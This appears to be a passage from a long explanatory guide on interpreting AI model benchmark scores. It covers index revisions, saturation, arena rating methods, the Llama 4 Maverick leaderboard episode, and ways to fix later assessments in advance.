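The known contributions add up to about 5.7 points, so the four remaining tests in version 4.3 must nearly have cancelled each other out. The four tests added in September supplied about 3.4 points. The most important of these was Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis said in a post that when it changed the tasks, it also replaced the Terminus 2 harness with the simpler mini-SWE-agent. The published scores don't show how much of Astra's 19-point lead depends on the new harness.

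The same arithmetic helps explain the tie on launch day. Even at its lower weight, AA-Omniscience put Astra about two points ahead. GDPval-AA, on which Astra was then roughly 80 Elo points behind, reduced that lead by 0.8 points, and the other tests together reduced it by about one more. The total looked unchanged because several smaller losses offset a large improvement in one area.

Some of those losses were probably real. Artificial Analysis observed that Astra averaged 24 turns per GDPval-AA task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so Astra may have stopped work too early. Sol still made better-looking documents than any other model on AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis continues to run GDPval-AA outside the index, and that score is useful alongside the total for anyone who wants a model to write business reports.

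The size of the lead also depends on the reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* lists both models at every setting on version 4.3. Astra led by 6 points at maximum effort, 11 at medium (its default), 12 at low and 17 with no reasoning. Comparing the two maximum scores therefore shows Astra's smallest lead, at a setting most people won't use for everything.

### How saturation hides a lead

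Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated test, in version 4.2 of its index. The six models in OpenAI's launch table scored within 3.4 percentage points of each other on it. Because the test had a weight of 6%, that spread was worth only 0.2 index points. Every leading model was getting nearly the same number of index points from the test, between five and six.

Percentages also make progress near the top look small. A model that goes from 92% to 96% has halved its errors, but its index score rises by only 0.24 points. If some of the remaining questions are faulty, even a perfect model can't gain the last few points. A saturated test therefore tends to understate a new leader's improvement, and the understatement grows with each generation until somebody replaces the test.

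CritPt, the physics test, is a useful example because its makers separated the easy questions from the hard ones. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 questions in CritPt v2 on all five attempts. Version 5.0 of the index uses only the other 40. Astra scored 72% on those at high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a difference of 11 points. If both models also solved all 30 easy questions, their scores on the full test would be 84% and about 78%:

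- Astra: (30 + 0.72 × 40) / 70 = 84%
- Opus 5.5: (30 + 0.61 × 40) / 70 = 78%

The easy questions would cut the lead nearly in half without either model doing anything differently.

Saturation can shrink a lead in this way but can't turn it into a deficit, so it only partly explains Astra's launch score. Removing GPQA Diamond could have directly changed Astra's lead over Sol by only about 0.2 points, plus whatever Astra gained on the tests that received its weight. The index also gave less weight to GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking. Unlike GPQA Diamond, these tests still separated the models, and they happened to put the older one ahead.

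### What other measures showed

Astra did better on Epoch AI's index (ECI). In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an ECI of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

A four-point ECI lead for Astra over Sol equals three to four months of progress at the recent rate. Astra came out two months after Sol, so this would be a good but not astonishing improvement. The lead is also uncertain, because the intervals for leading models are about six points wide and Astra's probably overlapped Sol's.

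The ECI deals with saturation automatically because its formula gives little influence to scores near the top of a benchmark, so nobody at Epoch has to decide when to remove GPQA Diamond. But the ECI also includes a lot of mathematics, which suited Astra. Some of the difference between the two indices on launch day therefore came from what they tested.

Other results also favoured Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in the same harness. Astra led Sol by two points at launch on Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding products. The lead was seven points after the company added Terminal-Bench 4.0 to that index too, although Astra was four points behind Sol on DeepSWE, another test in the index.

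The launch score of 61 therefore probably understated Astra relative to Sol. The amount is less certain, because much of the six-point lead depends on the tests and weights that Artificial Analysis chose after seeing the first result.

### A planned update or a convenient one

When it released version 4.2, Artificial Analysis said it had been building version 5 for months and had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major launches. It said it brought some of the changes forward because the leading models had improved so quickly in the preceding weeks. In the version 4.3 announcement, it added that each change "stands on its own merits".

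The record supports much of this. The launch-day copy of Astra's page already lists AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA among the tests the company ran, so the company did not invent them in response to Astra's score. Both stayed in version 5.0, as did GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0. The weight of held-out tests rose from 18% to 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.0, which looks like a steady plan. SciCode gained weight in version 4.2 even though Astra had done badly on it, and GDP.pdf lost half its weight in version 5.0 even though Astra had led it.

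Several changes were also clear improvements. SciCode's grader had stopped programs after 60 seconds and marked slow but correct code as wrong. Version 4.2 raised the limit to 300 seconds. The company also corrected errors in AA-LCR's answer key.

Critics objected to the timing of the revision. Many users had rated Astra well above Sol, and Astra had also scored well above Sol on several other tests, so the tie was embarrassing for the index's publisher, which revised the index the next day. An index is useful partly because it can contradict popular opinion. If its publisher revises it every time that happens, the index will drift toward the opinion it is supposed to test. Some critics agreed that the old index was wrong about Astra but still thought this was a bad way to fix it.

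The objection holds even if every individual correction is right. Suppose an index rates ten popular models, five of them three points too low and five three points too high, so the average error is zero. The publisher hears complaints only about the low scores, investigates them and corrects all five. The index now overrates the ten models by an average of 1.5 points.

A plan to add certain tests still left the company free to choose the weights and the release date. TNW's account of the launch-day results includes Astra's gain on AA-Briefcase, so the company could have known before it released version 4.2 that adding this test would help Astra against Sol. Nothing public shows that it chose the weights or the date to help Astra, but it had not published a schedule or a list of weights that would rule this out.

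The two accounts are compatible. The tests were probably already planned, and the company says the recent launches influenced the date. Version 4.3's agreement with users' opinions of Astra is therefore weak evidence that those opinions were right. The ECI and ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence because Epoch and ARC Prize did not rebuild their measures after the 61.

### Ways to make revisions more trustworthy

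One proposal is to release new versions of the index only on dates announced in advance, so that an awkward result couldn't trigger or delay a revision. But a saturated or faulty test would then stay in the index until the next date. If revisions had been quarterly, Astra might have stayed level with Sol for weeks. The publisher could make an exception for clear errors, such as SciCode's time limit, as long as it regraded every model. It would also help if the publisher announced its planned tests and weights in advance, much as CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro.

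Publishers could also show the old and new versions side by side for a few months. Readers would then have seen that Astra's lead over Sol was zero on one reasonable set of tests and six on another, which is more informative than either number alone. The company currently moves all models on its site to the new version when it makes a change. The extra cost would be modest for a flagship model, since running Astra on all of version 4.1.1 cost $3,013.

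A third idea is to commit to reviewing the tests after every major launch, including those whose results look right. This addresses the bias in the ten-model example most directly, because it would also catch scores that are too high. Artificial Analysis has made some revisions after results that nobody seems to have found embarrassing. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 a week after Claude Fable 5 took first place, nearly five points ahead of the best model from any other company, and Fable 5 stayed first. Artificial Analysis says the August update also left the leader unchanged. A public commitment would still be stronger than this record, because readers could check whether the company kept it.

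With version 5.0, the company also launched a separate Progress Index that tracks models on one continuous scale. Like the ECI, it is meant for comparisons across many months, for which the main index is poorly suited.

### Comparing scores within one version

Two models' scores on the Intelligence Index are comparable only if they come from the same version of the index. On version 4.3, OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored six points higher than its older one, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol scored 59 when Artificial Analysis listed it in July, and Astra scored 53 on 9 September, so comparing those two scores would make Astra look six points worse.

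Readers could have made the same mistake two months earlier. MEO Advisors copied the leaderboard on 7 June, before version 4.1, when GPT-5.5 had 60.2 points. GPT-5.5 had only 55 points on version 4.1, so Sol's 59 in July was a gain of four, but it looks like a small decline next to the June score.

A new version of the index can change models' scores by different amounts, so subtracting the same number from every score isn't a safe correction. The June revision lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by about five points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about eleven, which widened the gap between them from four points to ten. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, Astra's drop differed by five points from the 13 that the other leaders lost. If an older model has no score on the current version, an estimate based on models tested on both versions could easily be off by five points.

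The index version also affects the measured cost per task. Astra averaged $1.67 on version 4.1.1, $3.26 on version 4.3 and $6.24 on version 5.0. OpenAI had not changed its prices per token, but the newer tests involve longer tasks.

Matching scores from different dates can be just as misleading. Kimi K3 had 57 points in July, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 in November, but by then Kimi K3 had dropped to 44 on version 4.3. The November article's own comparison, between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, is sound because both models scored 57 on the current version. Anyone who saves a launch score should save the version number with it, and look up both models again before comparing them.

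## Using arena votes and practitioner reports as later evidence

Arena votes and users' reports are a useful check on a new model's launch score because they are based on questions that its developer didn't choose. But people also like answers for reasons other than correctness, and many have read other opinions of a model before they try it. An arena reduces these problems by hiding the models' names and adjusting the ratings for style, but ordinary reports have neither protection.

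### How votes become ratings

Arena first rated models with the Elo method from chess, which updates ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the *Bradley–Terry model*, which fits all the votes together. (LMSYS is the research group that ran the site then.) The ratings kept the familiar chess scale:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

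This is the same kind of S-curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. A computer program chooses the ratings that best reproduce all the recorded votes. Leads on this scale correspond to the following win rates:

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes won |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A 50-point lead therefore means that voters still prefer the lower-rated model about three times in seven.

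The formula also predicts results for models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, each lead is 100 points, so A should beat C in 76%. Real preferences may not follow this rule. Voters might prefer A's essays but C's code, and then the prediction would depend on what they happened to ask.

Long answers tend to win votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the calculation so that a model gets less credit for it:

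log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + (effect of length × length difference) + similar terms for headings, bold text and lists

The length difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A 20-token gap is therefore small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20 / 1,020 = 0.02) but large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20 / 60 = 0.33). Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, which matched what many users had been saying about it.

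In April 2025 *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by LMArena (as the company was then called), extended the method to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but the number of emojis made almost no difference once the calculation included the other features.

These adjustments can go too far. A longer answer may win because it explains the reasoning properly, and a calculation based on past votes can't fully separate the effect of better explanation from that of padding. Li and colleagues suggest randomised trials to tell the two apart. For now, the adjusted ratings, which Arena shows by default, are the better guide for readers who want short answers, while those who like detail may learn more from the unadjusted ones.

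### What the intervals allow

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* has a copy of the style-adjusted text leaderboard of 22 October 2026. The last column below applies the formula to its ratings:

| Model | Rank | Rating | 95% interval | Votes | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 1517.2 | 1510.6–1523.8 | 10,083 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 1508.7 | 1501.9–1515.5 | 10,322 | 51% |
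| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 1503.3 | 1499.1–1507.5 | 44,253 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 | 1485.1 | 1480.9–1489.4 | 42,713 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 1481.5 | 1477.6–1485.3 | 64,096 | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27 | 1479.9 | 1472.6–1487.3 | 8,305 | 55% |

Only 37 points separated first place from 27th, so a rank makes small differences look large. Arena now publishes a *rank spread* beside each rank to show this. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above its own. Claude Opus 5.5 was second, but its best possible rank was first because its interval overlapped the leader's. Claude Fable 5's best possible rank was second because Gemini's interval was entirely above its own.

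The table also shows that an arena can disagree with an index. At its launch in September, GPT-6.1 Sol was five points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index. On the text leaderboard it was five points behind, but the margin of error on that difference was about ±8.5, so voters had shown no clear preference for either model. The index mostly tests long technical and professional tasks, whereas text arena users make all sorts of requests, many of which the older model may already have handled well enough.

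### How ratings move after the first listing

A model's first rating comes from few votes. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, a model listed at the 1,000-vote minimum would have a margin of about ±20 points on the October leaderboard. A model first listed with about 4,400 votes would have a margin of ±9 points. Its rating could easily move by nearly that much over the following months even if neither the model nor voters' tastes changed.

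Arena has published the dated history of its leaderboards, so anyone can look up a model's first rating and a later one. Comparing the two numbers directly can mislead, because only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful. Arena sets the overall level by fixing the rating of one old model. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes charts that hold the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 for this purpose.

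*CHARM* (2025), a paper about AI systems that grade answers, shows how far leaderboard ratings can drift. Between the two dates on which its researchers retrieved ratings, one model gained 43 points and another gained 62. Most of the change was common to both, but the gap between them still shifted by 19 points, enough to turn an even split of votes into about 53 to 47. The useful measure is therefore a new model's lead over a chosen older model, read from the same leaderboard on both dates.

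Changes to the site also affect ratings. In May 2025 a new interface let users continue a conversation after voting, with two newly chosen models. About 30% of the votes that LMArena then analysed came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini models did better in later rounds when another Gemini model had written the previous answer, so part of the drop in their ratings came from continuing answers by non-Gemini models.

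A year later, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. The prompts in these chats are longer and harder, and more of them involve programming. The company found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the model used earlier in the chat came from the same developer. It corrected the ratings for both effects and warned that scores might shift as it added votes from previous months.

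Ranks change faster than ratings because new models keep arriving. AIgazine, reporting on an Arena analysis, says that a model stays in first place for about 35 days on average and that most former leaders leave the top ten after about seven months. A fall from first to eighth over a summer may only mean that seven better models came out, so it is poor evidence that the launch score was too high.

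### Llama 4 Maverick

In the best-known failure of an arena score, voters rated a different version of the model from the one the public could download. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a rating of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying*, a critical essay about the launch, reports that Meta's own materials attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version" that the company had optimised for conversation. According to the essay, researchers who compared the two versions found that the one in the arena wrote longer answers and used more emojis.

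The arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. According to the statement Willison reproduced, they released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. That version later ranked 32nd.

Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, called this "simply not true" and attributed the mixed results users were reporting to hosting companies that were still getting the model to run properly. This could explain some of the complaints, since hosting faults are common in a model's first days, but it didn't explain the arena score, which came from a different model.

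Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little and used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had left Meta by then and fallen out with its new AI leadership, but his remark is consistent with what was already public about the arena entry. The remark doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can choose a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers.

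Llama 4 is also a clear case where the early reception reversed. The launch-week story was that an open-weight model had nearly caught up with the best closed one, but within days the version people could use ranked 30 places lower on the same leaderboard. Even the experimental version dropped in rank when LMArena adjusted for style and tone. A reader could have avoided the mistake on the first day by comparing the name of the leaderboard entry, which ended in "Experimental", with the name of the released model.

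### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Meta had tested many more versions than the one it advertised. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million comparisons involving 243 models. They identified 27 private Meta variants and 10 from Google on the main arena in the first three months of 2025. Meta had another 16 on the arena for images, for a total of 43. A company that tests this many variants can publish the best result and withhold the others.

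Singh and colleagues tested how much this could matter by entering two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, in the arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the effect of choosing the best of many variants, but their figures conflict. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

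Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would produce a gain of about 11 points, which would disappear as new votes came in. It also said the 17-point difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their intervals overlap.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for the effect of luck alone. On the October 2026 leaderboard, a rating based on 3,000 votes would have a standard error of about six points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would then be rated about 13 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 12 points.

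But the variants a company tests usually differ, and if voters really do prefer one of them, fresh votes won't remove its advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that it helps them find the model best suited to the arena. Both can be true, but the distinction mattered with Llama 4, because the experimental version was good at winning votes and Meta released a different version. Luck is the smaller problem for a reader because its effect fades as new votes come in, while a model chosen for its popularity with arena voters may keep a high rating for as long as it stays on the site.

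Singh and colleagues also criticised unequal access to data. Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company. More comparisons make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more examples of what users ask. The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the arena listed only 47 as retired.

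Some of the dispute over these shares was about definitions. Arena objected to the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data and put the figure at 40.9%. The paper's figure, which is 8.9% in the published text, covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

In the paper's most striking result, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of arena data, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena had a better objection to this result, which was that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the same training would raise a rating based on human votes. It does suggest that training on arena data can improve a model's scores from a judge with preferences similar to the arena voters', with little benefit on other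 tasks.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena denied giving large companies special treatment and said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. It also said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024. But it agreed to state more clearly that developers could test several variants, and to mark retired models.

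### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena still allows private testing. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can enter several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before the test is finished. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit on the number of variants and for the scores of abandoned variants to be published, but the rules require neither.

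Other rules address what went wrong with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is public must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and must release it within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test that version. Once Arena starts to test a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the result. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days.

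The current rule on preliminary scores covers every privately tested model, whereas the one Arena proposed in its 2025 reply applied only to companies that tested more than ten models at once. The proposal required 2,000 votes after release. The current rule sets no threshold, so readers have to rely on the label.

Arena's April 2026 rules let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The later version no longer includes this permission. Arena also said in April that it might show new and leading models more often, but now mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". It says it reweights votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the ratings. Reweighting corrects for how often a model appears, but the developers of frequently shown models still see more of what users ask.

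The safest arena rating to use in a later assessment is one that isn't labelled preliminary and whose entry name matches the released model. The name may also include a harness. In July 2026, for example, Arena first listed GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding leaderboard with OpenAI's Codex harness, then listed it without the harness three weeks later.

### What practitioner reports can and can't show

A programmer who has used a model for a month knows things that an arena voter can't learn from two answers. For example, the model may lose track of a large project, ignore instructions after an hour or produce code that colleagues refuse to maintain. Such reports are often the first sign of a weakness that no benchmark covers, and even one person's report is valuable if it is specific and includes an example that others can repeat. Combining many such reports into an overall judgement is difficult.

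People who post about a model in its first week are not typical users. They chose to try it immediately, and many have a favourite company or an audience that expects an opinion. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises studies of online reviews, which found that early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do, and that existing ratings influence whether people post their own. Those studies looked at other products, but both effects seem likely for AI models.

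Early reports also share sources. On the night of Kimi K2 Thinking's release in November 2025, Willison (2025) published a note that drew on Moonshot's benchmark scores, a result from Artificial Analysis and a developer's account of running the model on two desktop computers. Willison's own test was to ask the model for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, through two different services. Willison identifies the source of each result, so a careful reader can count the note as one small new test. But someone who read five such notes, all citing the same Artificial Analysis result, might think five people had tested the model and agreed.

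Willison described the early reaction as very positive and asked whether Kimi could be the first open-weight model to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest, especially on long tasks with many tool calls. The following month, CAISI found Kimi ahead of Claude Opus 4 on short questions but behind it on long tasks. The early enthusiasm was right about some skills, but not about the long tasks that had attracted the most interest.

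Users with different tasks can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Even among active arena voters, personal rankings can differ widely from the overall one. A complaint that a model is "bad at code" may come from someone who builds websites or someone who maintains a compiler, and the complaint is hard to use without knowing which.

The product can also change without notice. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that compared two versions of ChatGPT's underlying model, released three months apart in 2023, and found large differences in behaviour. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a hobby project that charts the ratings of leading models, adds that arenas test models through the interface for programmers. Consumer apps may add their own instructions and filters, or switch to a compressed version of the model when demand is high. An app's users can therefore be right that it got worse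 even if the model's arena rating hasn't changed.

Users' standards change too. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters could choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad". In the fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model in a pair won as large a share of the votes that picked a winner as before.

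Harder questions might explain some of the increase. The increase persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, but their data didn't include the prompts themselves. They also identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Still, the result is a good reason to prefer comparisons between models to judgements of a single model. "Model A handles my spreadsheets better than model B" should mean much the same in March and September, but a user may call model A disappointing only because they have since tried something better.

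### Better ways to collect users' opinions

The simplest improvement is to collect reports by a fixed rule. Before a launch, a reader could decide to read every post from a list of 30 practitioners between the second and eighth weeks, and count only first-hand accounts that name a task and a model for comparison. The list should include people who are usually unimpressed. This won't make the sample representative, but it stops the reader from remembering only the most vivid posts, and it leaves out the first week, when most people have little experience to report.

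Surveys of developers can reach people who never post online. They are most useful if respondents report which model they used last week and for what, because people asked to name the best model may just repeat what they have heard. Surveys are slow, though, and many respondents will have moved on to a newer model by the time results appear.

Usage shares measure what people do, which can be more reliable than what they write. However, a model may gain users because it is cheap, it is the default in a popular product, or an employer has already paid for it. Figures from a single service such as OpenRouter also leave out everyone who goes directly to a developer. Keeping users after a cheaper rival appears is stronger evidence of a model's quality than attracting many in a free trial.

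Arena's agent leaderboard uses behaviour in a similar way, and its recent corrections show how easily such measures go wrong. Until September 2026, its *steerability* score counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena acknowledged that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to succeed, while one that got things right the first time got no credit. The score for recovering from command-line errors had a similar fault until October. Arena has fixed both, but the fixes shifted many models' scores. Comparing scores from before and after a correction may therefore show a change that no user would notice.

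Blind comparisons during normal work combine the strengths of an arena and a practitioner's report. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a system in which people using a chat app sometimes see two answers side by side and choose one. The ratings adjust for length and formatting, as Arena's do, and for loading time, because people may prefer whichever answer appears first. In September 2025 the system ranked GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second.

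A team can run its own blind comparison with tasks from its own work. One person gives the same tasks to the old model and the new one, removes the names, shuffles the answers and asks colleagues to choose the better one. With 25 comparisons, the margin of error is about ±20 percentage points, so only a win rate of around 70% or more would stand out from chance. Detecting a win rate of 57%, the equivalent of a 50-point arena lead, takes about 200 comparisons. A small trial can therefore show whether a new model is much better, which may be all a team needs to know before switching.

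### Fixing the later assessment in advance

With so many possible sources, a reader can easily find one that confirms a first impression. To prevent this, the reader can write down at launch what will count as the later assessment.

A team can start with an answerable question, such as whether the new model is better than its current one for a particular kind of work. If the developer claims that its model matches a rival, the rival is worth comparing too. Comparing models with each other avoids the drift in arena ratings and in users' standards.

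Ninety days after release is a reasonable default date for reviewing later evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had more than 42,000 votes twelve weeks after it joined the text leaderboard, and CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 within about a month of the launch. A much later review would often be too late to help with a purchase, because newer models would have replaced both models being compared.

Next, choose the sources and their weights. Held-out tests of the relevant skill deserve the most weight for technical work, and arena votes deserve more if the model will mostly talk to customers. Practitioner reports should get a small weight unless someone collected them by a fixed rule. Two sources that rely on the same test should share one weight. For each source, record +1 if the new model is clearly better, −1 if it is clearly worse and 0 if the difference is within the margin of error. Here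 is an invented example:

| Source | Result on day 90 | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out programming tests | Ahead by more than the margin of error | +1 | 40% |
| Arena rating, coding leaderboard | 6 points ahead, margin ±9 | 0 | 30% |
| Own blind trial | Won 66 of 100 comparisons | +1 | 20% |
| First-hand reports | Most prefer the old model | −1 | 10% |

The weighted total is 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.5. If the reader had decided beforehand that any total above +0.3 would count as better, the new model would pass. With four equal weights, the total would be only +0.25 and the model would fail, so the result's dependence on the weights should be noted. The result also isn't a consensus in the strict sense, because the first-hand reports conflict with the tests and the blind trial.

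The plan should include a rule for missing sources, since METR, for instance, never tests some models. The simplest rule is to divide the missing source's weight among the others in proportion to their existing weights, and to give no overall verdict if fewer than two kinds of evidence remain. A missing result shouldn't count as 0, because 0 means a tie.

When sources disagree, the record should include each verdict along with the exact model version, effort setting, harness or app, task type and date. These details often explain the disagreement. In the example, the people who prefer the old model might be using the new one at a lower effort setting, or they might care about speed, which the tests didn't measure. Either explanation would be more useful to the team than the total of +0.5.

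Evidence that arrives after the chosen date belongs in a second entry with its own date. The first entry should stay as it was, so that a late result can't change the answer to the original question unnoticed.

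## Looking for patterns by developer and model type

Many people discount a launch score according to who published it. They may believe that Chinese models never live up to their benchmarks, or that developers train small models to pass tests. Memorable cases can't confirm these beliefs, because people mostly remember the launches that surprised them. A fair test would select launches without regard to how the models were later judged, and measure the gap between launch score and later judgement the same way for each.

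### How to compare many launches

The first step is to list model launches. Artificial Analysis' *Articles* (2026) shows nine announcements of new models between 16 September and 6 October, so half a year would supply dozens of cases. The list should include little-noticed launches, such as Upstage's Solar Mini 4, as well as famous ones.

Looking for patterns by developer and model type requires each launch's score, the index version, the effort setting and the scores of older models on the same day, plus a later assessment from a date chosen in advance. Only models that appear on both dates should count, because new arrivals push older models down the rankings. Gemini 3 Pro led the text leaderboard when it came out in November 2025, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. It was fifth by 8 April 2026 in MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026),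 a bank's copy of the leaderboard, and 24th by 22 November on the list from Arena (2026). At least 13 of the 23 entries then above it were newer than the April list.

Index points, ratings and ranks need a common scale. Ranks are the simplest, but they hide how far apart the models are. Standard units keep the distances:

standard units = (score − average score) / standard deviation

gap = launch score in standard units − later score in standard units

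Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is one example. Willison (2026) recorded at the time that it scored 73 on the Intelligence Index in July 2025, ahead of three other closed models that Artificial Analysis named. The later scores below come from a 2026 table that Epoch AI published with a note on how long GPT-4 had led its capabilities index (ECI).

| Model | Index, July 2025 | Standard units | Later ECI | Standard units | Gap | Text Arena rank, November 2026 |
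|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 73 | +0.99 | 147.1 | +0.65 | +0.34 | 160 |
| o3 | 70 | +0.20 | 147.1 | +0.65 | −0.45 | 119 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | +0.20 | 146.2 | +0.16 | +0.04 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 64 | −1.39 | 143.1 | −1.46 | +0.07 | 128 |

Grok 4's lead over o3 disappeared on Epoch's scale, but its gap is equivalent to only about 1.3 points on the original index. Arena's voters, however, ranked it last of the four. Whether Grok 4 was overrated at launch therefore depends heavily on which later assessment is used, which is a good reason to calculate separate gaps for benchmarks and votes.

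The last step is to average the gaps for each group of launches and calculate a 95% interval:

average gap ± t × standard deviation of the gaps / √(number of launches)

The multiplier t is about 2.8 for five launches and 2.1 for twenty. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of one unit, five launches give a margin of ±1.2 units and twenty give ±0.5. The true margin is wider when several launches are from the same model family, because related models share training data and tend to have similar gaps.

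### Fifteen launches from 2025 and 2026

The table below combines launch scores with later arena ranks and private tests. A dash means there is no reliable figure. "Below 15" means the model was on Arena's text leaderboard but not in its top 15.

| Model | Release | Launch index (version) | Text Arena rank, 22 November 2026 | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 73 (2025 version) | 160 | – |
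| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 67, medium effort (2025 version) | 113, high effort | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | – | 24 | CritPt: 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 47 | CritPt: 4.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 108 | CritPt: 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 57 (4.0) | 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | Below 15 | ARC-AGI-2: 85.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | First place (4.0) | 6 | AA-Briefcase: 1583 |
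| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 51 (4.1) | Below 15 | PortBench: 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 59 (4.1) | Below 15 | AA-Briefcase: 1495 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 57 (4.1) | Below 15 | AA-Briefcase: 1547 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 66 (4.1.1) | 9 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Above 61 (4.1.1) | 12 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 61 (4.1.1) | Below 15 | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% |
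| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | First place (4.3) | 5 | – |

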